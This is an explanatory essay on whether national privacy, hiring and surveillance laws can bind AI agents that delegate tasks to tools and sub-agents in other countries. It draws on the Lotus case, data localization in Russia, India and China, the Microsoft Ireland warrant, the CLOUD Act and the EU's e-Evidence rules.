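# Can national rules bind AI agents that delegate work across borders?

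## How agents delegate work, and how a state's rules reach across borders

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools and other online services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent filling a vacancy may read the applications, order background checks, look up salaries and book interviews. It may also pass some of that work to other companies' software without a person approving each step. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which uses a web browser, in January 2025, and the networking site LinkedIn has introduced a hiring assistant. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives both as examples.

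A delegation chain is the sequence of agents, tools and hosted models through which a task passes. The firms involved are often based in different countries. States make law for a territory, and their courts, police and regulators mostly work inside it. Lawyers have therefore begun to ask whether a state's rules on privacy, hiring or security still bind a task whose parts run in several countries. They asked similar questions about websites in the 1990s, and about ships long before that. The answer depends partly on who runs each step and where, and partly on a few old principles of international law.

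### How a task moves through the chain

Every agent runs in a loop. The agent's software sends a request to the language model, acts on the reply, and includes the outcome in the next request. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares the documentation of six leading developers, treats this loop, together with access to tools, as what makes a system an agent. On this account, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model that runs in a loop and has permission to change a database has a great deal.

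Each request to a hosted model is a model call. The computation that produces the reply is called inference, and it happens in a particular data center. The call must include the text the model needs. With Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, the developer's software resends the earlier exchange with each new request, so a CV sent in the first call is sent again in later ones unless the software trims the history.

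To use a tool, a model usually outputs the tool's name and inputs. The developer's software then contacts the tool and includes the result in its next call to the model. The firm that hosts the model therefore receives what the tools return as well as what the user first supplied.

A developer with only a few tools can describe them all to the model at the start. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a documentation page for developers, Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50, and a typical set of five connected services takes up about 55,000 tokens (fragments of words) before any work begins. So the developer can instead supply a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools for the model to search. The model writes a query, gets up to five matches by default, and calls one of them. The catalogue is closed, meaning the developer's software must send a full description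 of every tool with every request.

Many of these tools sit on other companies' servers, which agents usually reach through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its specification lets an agent's software ask a server what it offers before making any other request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The software may then keep a copy of the server's tool list for a period that the server sets, according to the project's preview of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a developer fills the catalogue from such lists, a server's operator can change the tools available to the agent between tasks.

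An agent can also hand work to another agent, which becomes its sub-agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent that plans a piece of research and then creates several others to search in parallel. Those sub-agents belong to one company's product, but an agent can also pass part of a task to an existing agent that another firm runs. A second standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, covers the messages between the two agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes both protocols as maturing quickly. Delegation looks much like a tool call to the first agent, which sends a request and gets back a result. In between, the receiving agent makes its own model calls and may delegate again, possibly without the first agent learning of it.

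### Who decides where each step runs

The developer makes the early decisions by choosing the model and compiling the catalogue, and can often fix where inference runs. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a parameter that sets this location for each request. The default value is "global", which allows inference to run in any available geography. A separate setting controls where data is stored and where some other processing happens, such as running code.

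The firm that deploys the agent may itself be able to control where the model runs. Anthropic sells some business customers an option to keep inference in the United States, but warns them that it does not cover connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which process data on their own infrastructure.

The cloud provider often makes the last choice about where a request is processed. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer can pick a geography such as the US or the EU, and AWS then selects the region within it. A customer can also use *Global cross-Region inference*, which can send the request to supported commercial regions anywhere in the world. For calls that start in its Zurich region, AWS picks the destination based on current capacity and performance. AWS put the saving from global routing at about 10 percent for one Claude model, compared with keeping the call in a single region,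 so a customer who wants a fixed location may have to pay more.

An agent chooses a country only indirectly, by choosing a tool and therefore the tool's operator. Anthropic's tool search covers the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs. No one is required to include a location in those fields, and when it is missing, the model chooses without that information.

### A hiring agent in Paris

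Suppose a company in Paris is filling a job there, and all the applicants live in France. The company uses a hiring agent from a French software developer, which runs the agent's own code in a data center near Paris. Such agents are ordinary enough that the law firm Baker McKenzie's standard example is one that schedules recruiting interviews and evaluates candidates. For each applicant, the agent uses five outside services.

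| Service | Operator's home state | What the service receives | Place of processing | Who chose the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | United States | The CV, then the results from every other service | Any region with free capacity, because the developer left the location setting at its default | The developer |
| Personality test | United States | The applicant's answers to a questionnaire | United States | The employer |
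| Identity check | United Kingdom | A passport scan and a photograph | United Kingdom | The employer |
| Skills platform, which uses an agent of its own | Singapore | Samples of the applicant's work | Singapore | The agent, from its catalogue |
| Salary tool | Switzerland | Job title, years of experience and current pay | Zurich, plus a model call that the cloud provider may route to another country | The agent, from its catalogue |

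A separate company operates each service. The results come back to Paris, and the agent sends them out again in its next model call, so the American model company receives the outcome of the British identity check and the score from Singapore. For the next applicant, the agent might find a different skills platform in its catalogue, perhaps one in India, and the fourth row would change without anyone in Paris deciding that it should.

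The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns roles to the parties in an arrangement like this. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a subprocessor is a firm that the processor brings in to help. A processor needs the controller's written authorization before it engages a subprocessor. That authorization can be general, but the processor must then announce any change and give the controller a chance to object. The processor must also bind the new firm by contract to the same data protection duties. These rules suit a list of suppliers that changes a few times a year. They are harder to apply to agents because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, a tool chosen while the agent is working may come with no prior contract. The role of each company in the Paris chain is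 open to argument and depends on its contract and on what it does with the data.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The United States can make it a crime for an American company to bribe an official in another country, but it cannot send police there to arrest the company's manager unless that country agrees.

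The classic statement on how far a state's law reaches across borders comes from a case about a shipping accident. In August 1926 a French mail steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct aboard a French ship outside Turkish waters. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, which found for Turkey in September 1927. The judges tied six to six, and the president cast the deciding vote.

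The court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Within its own territory, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkey stayed within both limits because it arrested Demons in a Turkish port for a death aboard a Turkish ship.

A 1958 treaty reversed the judgment's result for collisions, leaving prosecution to the ship's flag state or the officer's own country. Many lawyers also reject its idea that a state may regulate whatever international law does not prohibit, and say there must be a genuine connection between the state and the conduct. The judgment's limit on enforcement has held up far better. A state can easily write a rule that applies abroad, but in practice, to enforce it, the state needs to have within its reach a person to arrest,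 a company to fine, or a bank account or server to seize, or else get another government's help.

### Four facts to which law can attach

To regulate an act abroad, a state needs a fact that connects the act to the state. For data and computing, states rely mainly on four such facts.

The simplest basis for applying a state's rules is where the data or computation sits. Officials can inspect or seize a machine inside their borders, and some states also require companies to keep certain data in the country (data localization). Location is a fairly reliable basis for regulating a database. It is much weaker for a model call that a cloud provider sends wherever it has capacity at that moment, and the Paris chain involves at least five locations.

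Control works differently, because the state orders a company within its reach to act on data or equipment elsewhere. The United States is well placed to do this, since three American companies held almost two thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, according to figures cited by the House of Lords Library, a research service of the British Parliament. The EU has responded by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the newsletter *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, the reasoning is that a provider under US law must obey US orders regardless of its contracts. The proposal would therefore sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, from infrastructure located in the EU up to a supply chain free of interference from other countries. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

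A state can also claim authority over conduct abroad that has effects at home. The best-known statement of this idea comes from a 1945 antitrust case against the aluminum company Alcoa, in which an American appeals court held that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad if it has consequences at home that the state condemns. In the hiring example, the effects are clearly in France, where the applicants live and win or lose a job. Such effects give a state a good reason to make a rule, but they do not by themselves enable it to enforce the rule against someone abroad, so fines under these rules often go unpaid.

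Finally, a state's reach can depend on who supplies the technology. American export controls have long extended to goods that foreign factories make with American components or know-how. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models within days of their launch. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) treats the episode as a warning about Europe's dependence on American companies. A government that acts on the supplier does not need to trace the chain of delegation, because every chain that uses the model loses access to it. But only a few states are home to suppliers that others cannot easily replace.

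### The dispute of the 1990s

People already disagreed thirty years ago about whether these connections could survive the internet. "Law and Borders" (1996), by David Johnson and David Post, argued that they could not. Johnson and Post wrote that territorial borders make sense as the limits of a legal system because four things normally follow them: the power to enforce, the effects of conduct, the consent of the people governed, and the notice that travelers get when they pass from one set of rules to another. In their view, none of the four followed territorial borders online. A website was equally present everywhere, and users got no notice that they were crossing a border. If each state could regulate a site because its residents could read it, every site would be subject to every country's laws at once. They proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a distinct place and defer, where they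 could, to the rules that its operators and users developed.

Jack Goldsmith replied in "Against Cyberanarchy" (1998) that online transactions, like letters and telephone calls, take place between real people in different territories, and that courts had long had methods for deciding whose law should govern such dealings. He thought the fear of facing every country's law at once was exaggerated, relying on the same limit that the Lotus judgment had laid down. A state can enforce its rules only against those with a presence or assets in its territory, and most people who put things online have neither in most countries. The state can still act within its own borders, through local users, internet providers, banks and the local assets of foreign firms. He also argued that regulation doesn't have to stop every violation, since it often works by making the forbidden activity harder or more expensive.

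An early case mostly supported Goldsmith's view. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo, which had a French subsidiary, to keep French users out of auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could recognize about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and the judge accepted an imperfect filter. But in January 2001 Yahoo banned such items from its auctions worldwide. It described this as its own decision, though Johnson and Post had worried about this kind of spillover from one country's law to internet users elsewhere.

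Post returned to the argument in 2002. He granted that a single online transaction resembles an old-fashioned cross-border one, but argued that scale makes a difference, because rules that work when few transactions cross borders may fail when nearly all of them do. I think most lawyers would agree that Goldsmith's view has better described the two decades since, but Post's argument about scale was never really refuted.

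### What agents might change

Goldsmith's argument requires a local party through whom the state can act, and agent chains usually have one. In the example, it is the employer in Paris. Baker McKenzie reports that American law generally holds the people and companies behind an agent accountable, and that a recent California statute bars defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A state therefore usually has a defendant, but that defendant may not know enough about the chain, or control enough of it, for an order to have any effect further along.

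Speed is the most obvious change and probably the least important. Kolt expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor, and Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer legal questions about agents slowly and after the fact. Yet card payments and securities trades already cross borders in fractions of a second, and regulators cope by requiring firms to build the rules into their systems beforehand and keep records. Speed does the most harm when a step can't be reversed, such as sending a passport scan to a foreign server, because a court ruling a year later can't undo the transfer.

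The number of hops matters more. If each of five steps could go to any of ten suppliers, there are 100,000 possible chains. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also notes that the possible paths multiply as chains lengthen. This is Post's argument about scale in a new setting. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a study of EU and US governance, adds that calling tools at run time makes the chain of actions harder to see. But most agents rest on models from a small number of suppliers, so many of those 100,000 chains would pass through the same few model companies and clouds. Such a firm is a point of control because a state can give it orders and the chain cannot easily do without it. In the example, France has no such hold on the model because the company that runs it is American.

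Commentators disagree about what an agent's choices at run time mean for regulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's actions, and so its risks, depend on its environment, tools and permissions, which fits poorly with the EU AI Act's regulation of models and systems as separate products. Osmond and Jego are more optimistic, because people write the prompts, permissions and code that limit what an agent can do, and the law can regulate those people. Anthropic's tool search partly supports their view, since the model can only find tools that the developer has put in the catalogue, and a developer under orders from a French regulator could remove every tool outside Europe. The American common law of agency contains a similar idea. Kolt notes that it allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that its principal consents, or in an emergency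 when it cannot reach the principal.

That kind of control weakens at the first handover to another firm. The developer in France does not write the catalogue that the Singapore platform's agent uses, and the messages between the two agents don't have to disclose what the platform calls next. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. This gap has prompted proposals for agents to carry verified credentials as they pass work along.

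## Data localization in Russia, India and China

A state that cannot enforce its rules on data held abroad can pass a data localization law to try to keep the data from leaving. Russia, India and China have each had such a law for years and have applied it to some of the world's largest companies, so their experience shows fairly well how far a state can enforce its rules by controlling where data is kept.

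Data localization laws vary in strictness, and *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), an OECD paper, gives examples. Some laws only require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country. Sweden's Accounting Act, for instance, requires businesses to store their accounts in Sweden for seven years but lets them keep another set elsewhere. Other laws require a company to store the data only in the country, which rules out lasting copies abroad but may still allow brief processing there. The strictest laws require a company to both store and process the data only in the country.

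Del Giovane and colleagues counted 96 localization measures in 40 countries in early 2023, about half of them adopted since 2015. More than two thirds of the measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data abroad. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, was still using that count in March 2026. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) covers 146 countries and lists 106 transfer bans or local processing requirements, compared with 44 requirements to store a local copy. *Geopolitical Tensions in Digital Policy* (Giardini and Bossard, 2025) counts guidelines and enforcement actions as well as laws. Russia has the most entries, with 14 of 81, followed by India with 12 and China with 8.

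### Russia

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's localization law in July 2014, and it took effect in September 2015. Companies that collected personal data from Russian citizens had to record, store, update and retrieve it "using databases situated in the territory of Russia", as translated in *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), a note by the consulting firm B1. In *Personal data to be stored in Russia only*, Richter (2014) expected the law to affect mainly foreign social networks, email services and travel booking sites. Lawyers assumed that a company could also hold the data abroad once it was in a Russian database. The law therefore worked much like a requirement to keep a copy in Russia, except that the Russian copy had to be made first.

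Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, began enforcement with LinkedIn. In August 2016 a Moscow district court ruled that LinkedIn had broken the law by not storing its data about Russians in Russia and by processing data about people who had never registered with it, according to Hunton's *Russia Set to Block Access to LinkedIn*. LinkedIn lost its appeal on November 10. A week later the regulator ordered the site blocked, the first such block against a major social network according to Fortune's *Russia Starts Blocking LinkedIn Social Network* (2016). Russians still could not reach the site in 2022, as The Moscow Times noted in *Russia Fines WhatsApp, Snapchat, Tinder for Data Law Violations* (2022). LinkedIn lost its Russian users because of the block, but the data the company already held was not moved to Russia as a result.

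Russia fined the larger American companies instead. In August 2021 a court ordered Facebook to pay 15 million rubles, Twitter 17 million and WhatsApp 4 million, about $485,000 in all, according to Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021). Facebook's fine was roughly equal to one minute of its revenue that year. WhatsApp was fined again in July 2022, for 18 million rubles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia fines WhatsApp* (2022). Google's fine of 15 million rubles in November 2023 was its third on the same charge, according to IAPP's *Google fined for Russian privacy shortcoming* (2023). In August 2026 a Moscow court fined Google another 3.8 million rubles, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026). Google has evidently decided that it can tolerate the fines.

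Roskomnadzor listed Apple, Microsoft, Samsung, PayPal and Booking.com among the companies that had begun to comply with the data storage law, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines US Web Giants for Breaching Data Storage Law* (2021). Most of these sold devices or handled payments in Russia, so they probably had more to lose there than a free social network did.

Since July 2025 the law has banned companies from using databases outside Russia when they collect Russians' data. The law firm Denuo notes that companies often used a Russian database only to pass the data on to systems abroad, and that this may now be illegal. The new text also no longer names the "operator" (roughly the GDPR's controller) as the party with the duty, so B1 thinks it probably binds contractors too. Lawyers disagree about whether a company may still keep a second copy abroad. EPAM (2025), a note from another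 law firm, describes one reading that would ban even mirror databases and another under which little has changed.

EPAM adds that the ban may apply to foreign companies with no presence in Russia. Russian courts mostly can't reach such companies, so a separate law requires large foreign websites to open a local office, which Russians call "landing". Russia fined Google and TikTok in October 2026 for refusing to do so (Antipov, 2026, *Google и TikTok наказали не за контент*). It has the same difficulty with these fines as with those for data storage.

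### India

*Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), a letter from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, required every payment system provider to store all its payment data "in a system only in India", including the full details of each transaction. The stated purpose was to give the bank's supervisors "unfettered" access. Companies had six months to comply, and then had to submit an audit by an approved firm, signed off by their boards. If a payment had a foreign part, they could also store the data for that part abroad.

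The companies asked how this applied to payments they processed abroad, and the bank published its answers in June 2019 under the same title. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019) let them process payments abroad but required them to delete the data there and bring it back to India within 24 hours or one business day, whichever came first. The order therefore requires storage only in India but allows processing elsewhere, although Del Giovane and colleagues put it in their strictest group. The answers also made each licensed company responsible for the vendors, payment gateways and other intermediaries it used.

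In April 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from taking on new customers in India from May 1, and that July it did the same to Mastercard. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards. The bank lifted the ban on Diners Club in November 2021, on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express in August 2022, after each company showed that it complied. American Express had missed the original deadline by almost four years, so even this order, the most successful of the three, was slow to take effect.

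### China

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. Article 37 requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" (networks in fields such as energy, finance and transport) to store personal information and "important data" from their Chinese operations inside China. If they need to send any of it abroad, they must first pass a security assessment. Regulators could fine an offender up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000 at the time), suspend its business or revoke its license. In February 2018 Apple handed the iCloud accounts of its mainland customers to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying the new laws to iCloud.

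In September 2022, regulators extended the assessment to companies that handled personal data on a million people or more, and to those that in the preceding year had sent abroad the data of 100,000 people or the sensitive data of 10,000. According to Del Giovane and colleagues, the company assesses its own risks and applies to the provincial regulator, after which the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has 45 days to decide. Approval lasted two years. Letting someone abroad view data held in China also counted as a transfer.

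China loosened these rules after multinational companies complained about the burden, moving toward a system of permits with many exceptions while Russia moved toward a ban. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) extended approvals to three years and let companies that export sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people in a year use a standard contract or a certificate instead of an assessment. Mondaq's *Data Security in China* lists six exempt situations, including international trade, academic cooperation, emergencies and managing staff across borders. Free trade zones may also publish lists of restricted data, and companies there can export anything not on the list without an assessment, contract or certificate, as Giardini and Bossard explain.

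### Why India got the clearest result

The Reserve Bank was dealing with a few companies, all of which needed its license and wanted to grow in India. It could check what they did by auditing a well-defined set of records. Its sanction hurt the companies more each month but let existing cardholders keep their cards, so the bank could wait for the companies to comply.

Russia applied its localization duty to every company with Russian users. To enforce it, the government could either impose fines too small to matter or block a service, which also hurt its users. Chinese regulators could threaten companies' licenses in a market that few wanted to leave. But they defined the regulated categories so broadly that ordinary business, such as managing a multinational's staff, needed permission until they exempted it.

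### Costs and aims

Companies that answered a 2022 OECD-WTO questionnaire expected their data management costs to rise by about 16 percent if they had to store data locally, and by about 55 percent if they were also banned from transferring it abroad. Only 85 companies answered in full, and their answers were estimates. The higher figure also depends heavily on the researchers' decision to assign a cost increase of 500 percent to companies that said they would stop operating. About 8 percent of respondents said so, which would account for some 40 of the 55 percentage points.

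*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) models what would happen if every country adopted the same data rule. It estimates that requiring local storage while still allowing transfers would lower world GDP by less than 0.1 percent. Banning transfers in finance, telecommunications and computer services would lower it by 0.5 percent, and banning them in all sectors by about 4.5 percent. These hypothetical scenarios don't measure what the Russian, Indian or Chinese laws have cost, but they suggest that banning transfers does far more economic damage than requiring a local copy.

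There is much less evidence on whether the laws achieve their aims. About 70 percent of the companies in the questionnaire doubted or were unsure that localization helped privacy, security or domestic innovation, but these companies pay for it. Payment firms also told Del Giovane and colleagues that the rules weaken fraud detection, because their models learn from fewer transactions. India's aim was narrower and easier to meet, since supervisors can more easily see payment records that are kept in the country.

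A state may not need localization even for supervision. Denmark dropped its local storage rule for company accounts by 2015 and now requires only that the authorities can easily get the records. Brazil lets banks use foreign cloud services if its central bank has an agreement to exchange information with the foreign supervisor. Both approaches still depend on a local company that the state can give orders to.

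### Could such a rule hold for a model call?

A model's host needs the text of a call only for the seconds it takes to answer and does not have to store it afterwards. So whether a localization law restricts the call depends on what the law requires.

| Duty | Is a call to a foreign model allowed? |
|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Yes, once the company has its own copy |
| Store only at home | Yes, if everyone abroad who receives the text deletes it in time |
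| Process only at home | No |
| Get permission to export | Only if the regulator has approved the transfer or an exemption applies |

Suppose an Indian bank uses an agent to examine disputed card payments, and the agent's model runs in Singapore. The Reserve Bank's 2019 FAQ would probably allow this if the data were deleted from systems in Singapore within a day. But model companies often keep the inputs and outputs of their models for days or weeks to investigate misuse, which would break the rule. The tools the agent contacts may also store what they receive, so the bank would need each company in the chain to promise prompt deletion.

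The Indian order suits agents well in one respect. It makes the licensed company answer for its intermediaries, so the Reserve Bank wouldn't have to find a sub-agent or work out where it was. It could sanction the company, which would then have a strong reason to remove from the agent's catalogue any tool whose operator had not agreed to the terms.

Compliance would be harder to prove for a model call than for a payment database. An auditor can inspect the database and confirm where it is, but a finished call leaves only the host's logs, and a rule that requires deletion destroys some of that evidence. The auditor would have to trust the host's account of where each call ran and what it kept, and rely on the promises about regional processing that cloud providers now sell.

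If a law requires text to be processed only inside the country, there should be no copies abroad to delete, because the text may not leave. But the model must then run in data centers in that country. If the provider has none, the law effectively bans that model, and companies would have to run another one locally.

China's rules cover model calls most directly. They treat sending data abroad as a transfer whether or not anyone stores it there, so a call to a foreign model is an export even if the host deletes the text at once. A Chinese company with a hiring agent like the one in Paris might not qualify for the staff-management exemption, which covers a company's own employees rather than applicants. If the company handled enough sensitive data to need an assessment, the agent could not pick a new foreign skills platform mid-task, because it would have to wait 45 days for an answer. The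 company would have to limit the agent to recipients the regulator had already approved, and that limit would not cover the services those recipients' own agents called.

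## The Microsoft warrant in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

A state can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad, instead of requiring that the data be kept in the country. American courts had done this with bank records and other papers for decades. In 2013 a warrant for one email account stored in Dublin raised the question of whether they could also do it with data in the cloud.

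### One account in Dublin

In December 2013 James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars service providers from disclosing their customers' messages but lets the government compel disclosure under specified procedures. These are stricter for more revealing information. A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber details, but the government usually needs a warrant for the content of messages, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

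Microsoft handed over the account's non-content data, which it kept in the United States, according to Justia's summary of *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). It refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Ireland. Microsoft chose each customer's data center partly by the country the customer gave when signing up, which it did not check.

Microsoft argued that a warrant authorizes a search of a place, and that an American judge cannot authorize a search in Ireland. A subpoena, by contrast, orders a person to hand over whatever they control, wherever it is. Francis decided that a warrant under the 1986 Act was a hybrid of the two. A judge had to approve it, as with a search warrant, but the government served it on a company, as with a subpoena, and no agent entered a building. The district's chief judge agreed in July 2014.

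In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and both sides accepted that Congress had not done so in the 1986 Act. The court therefore had to decide whether this warrant applied the Act at home or abroad. Under the Supreme Court's test, the answer depends on the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct or interest it is mainly about, and on where the relevant conduct happens. The appeals court found that the Act's focus was the customer's privacy, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where the emails were.

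One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, agreed with the result but thought the case very close. Microsoft's staff could do everything the warrant required from their desks in the United States. Lynch also doubted that an invasion of privacy takes place where the server is, and suggested that the customer's home made at least as much sense as the location. He would have seen the case differently if the government had wanted an American resident's emails, but this customer was probably Irish. Lynch (2016) called on Congress to revise a "badly outdated statute". In January 2017 the full court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place.

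### When software chooses the location

Before the Microsoft ruling, Google produced emails in response to American warrants regardless of where it stored them. Afterward, it searched only its data centers in the United States. According to *In Re Google Magistrate Opinion* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Google produced nothing for two accounts because it stored all their data abroad.

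In August 2016, magistrate judges in Pennsylvania issued two warrants for four Google accounts. The suspects and the victims of their alleged crimes all lived in the United States. Google again withheld any data it could not confirm was stored in the country. According to Rueter (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*, the company's network automatically moved some kinds of data between data centers whenever that improved speed or reliability. It also split some files into pieces, called shards, and stored them in several countries at once. A file could move to another country after a judge signed a warrant but before Google received it. For some services, Google said it could not determine where a user's data was.

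The Microsoft ruling was hard to apply to such a network. The appeals court had assumed that a message in the cloud has an identifiable physical location, as it did in Microsoft's case. The usual alternative to a warrant was to ask a foreign government for the evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), but American prosecutors didn't know which government to ask. By the time anyone traced a shard to Finland, the software might have moved it to Chile. A single shard was also unreadable without the others, and the only Google employees allowed to retrieve messages for the authorities worked in the United States. The government argued that if Google was right, no legal procedure anywhere could reach some of this data.

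Rueter ordered Google to produce it. He accepted for the sake of argument that the law's focus was privacy, then asked where the invasion of privacy would occur. He found that copying a file from a foreign server to California was not a seizure, since the account holder could still use it and Google moved users' data all the time without telling them. The search would happen when an FBI agent read the copy in Pennsylvania. He did not think this offended any other country, because no one could identify the country affected.

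Google asked a district judge to review the order. Sánchez (2017), in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*, upheld it that August on broader grounds. In his view, the relevant part of the Act was mainly about disclosure, which Google would make in the United States. He rejected Google's comparison with a bank ordered to empty a customer's safe deposit box at a foreign branch, because a paper in a box is in one place, while a sharded email is readable only after someone reassembles it. He also noted that American employees directed the whole search from California, even if the queries ran on servers abroad. By then every other trial-level judge who had ruled on the question had also rejected the Microsoft decision.

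The Pennsylvania rulings are the closest precedent for an agent that chooses where work is done. Google had not picked a country for any particular email, just as no one in Paris picks a country for a particular model call. The judges disregarded the software's choice of location and asked which company could retrieve the data. On that reasoning, a cloud provider gains no protection from American orders by routing model calls to any region with free capacity.

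The comparison is limited because Google's software moved data between Google's own machines, so one company could always get everything back. An agent that picks a skills platform from a catalogue sends the data to a different company, and the first company may be unable to retrieve it. The Pennsylvania cases were also domestic except for where the data was stored. No foreign government objected, and no one identified a foreign law that Google would break.

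### The CLOUD Act

The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case on February 27, 2018. Several justices asked whether Congress should settle the matter, and a bill that Microsoft supported was already pending. Congress attached the bill to a spending law, which President Trump signed on March 23. The government then got a new warrant for the Dublin account under the new law. In April the Supreme Court declared the case moot, so it never ruled on whether Microsoft had been right about the old law.

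The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, requires a provider to preserve and disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Control is the broadest of the three terms, and the Act does not define it. American courts have long used the term for subpoenas. They generally find that a company controls a document if it has the legal right to obtain it, though some ask only whether it can obtain it in practice. An American parent company usually controls the records of a wholly owned subsidiary. The Act did not change which companies American courts have jurisdiction over, but a foreign company that does enough business in the United States can be subject to the Act.

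The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order within 14 days if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar right to object. The judge weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider faces abroad, and whether investigators could get the data in time by other means. If the foreign government doesn't qualify, the provider must rely on an older doctrine called comity, under which courts weigh much the same factors with more discretion.

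The agreements let police in each country serve orders directly on providers in the other. Without an agreement, the 1986 Act still forbids American providers to give message content to a foreign government, so British police investigating a murder in Leeds used to need an MLAT request to get a suspect's Gmail. Now they can serve their order directly on Google. The foreign government must limit such orders to serious crime and submit them to independent review, and it may not target Americans or people in the United States.

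The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. The US Justice Department told Congress that in the British agreement's first two years, British authorities sent American providers more than 20,000 requests, almost all of them for wiretaps, while American authorities sent British providers 63. One would expect this imbalance when most people in both countries use American services.

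It is harder to tell how often the United States uses its own power over data stored abroad. Osler's *La souveraineté des données au vu du CLOUD Act*, a note by a Canadian law firm, says that the large cloud providers' transparency reports show very few disclosures of business customers' content stored outside the United States. These figures come from the providers, who want to reassure such customers. They also cover requests under criminal law, while Europeans worry at least as much about American intelligence surveillance, which has twice led the EU's top court to strike down a data transfer agreement.

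*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* separates this power to demand data from the power to cut off a service, and argues that buying from a European-owned provider is only a partial defense against either. If a European cloud service uses an American company for support or software, and that company can access the data, the data is still subject to American legal process. The paper argues that only the US government can really limit the power, by setting clear rules for itself.

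### Europe's own orders

The EU now has a similar law. Since August 18, 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order for electronic evidence directly to a service provider in another. As under the CLOUD Act, the order applies wherever the provider stores the data. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Orders for message content need a judge's approval and generally an offense that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

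The law applies to any covered company that offers services in the EU, even if it has no office there. To make this enforceable, a companion directive requires each company to name an establishment or legal representative in the Union to receive orders. The representative can be held liable along with the company for noncompliance. Russia's "landing" law has the same aim. The EU is more likely to succeed because few large providers would give up the EU market, although a small tool company in Singapore might never hear of the requirement.

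The 1986 Act still forbids American providers to give the content of messages to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States, so a provider that receives a European order can face conflicting laws. The European Commission opened talks on an agreement in 2019, and both sides paused them while the EU finished its own law. They resumed talks in 2023 but had not reached an agreement by the end of 2025. One difficulty is that the CLOUD Act requires the Attorney General to assess each foreign government's legal system, while the EU wants a single agreement for all 27 members. Until there is an agreement, a provider can object that a European order conflicts with American law. A European court then weighs the two countries' interests much as an American judge would, and may uphold the order anyway.

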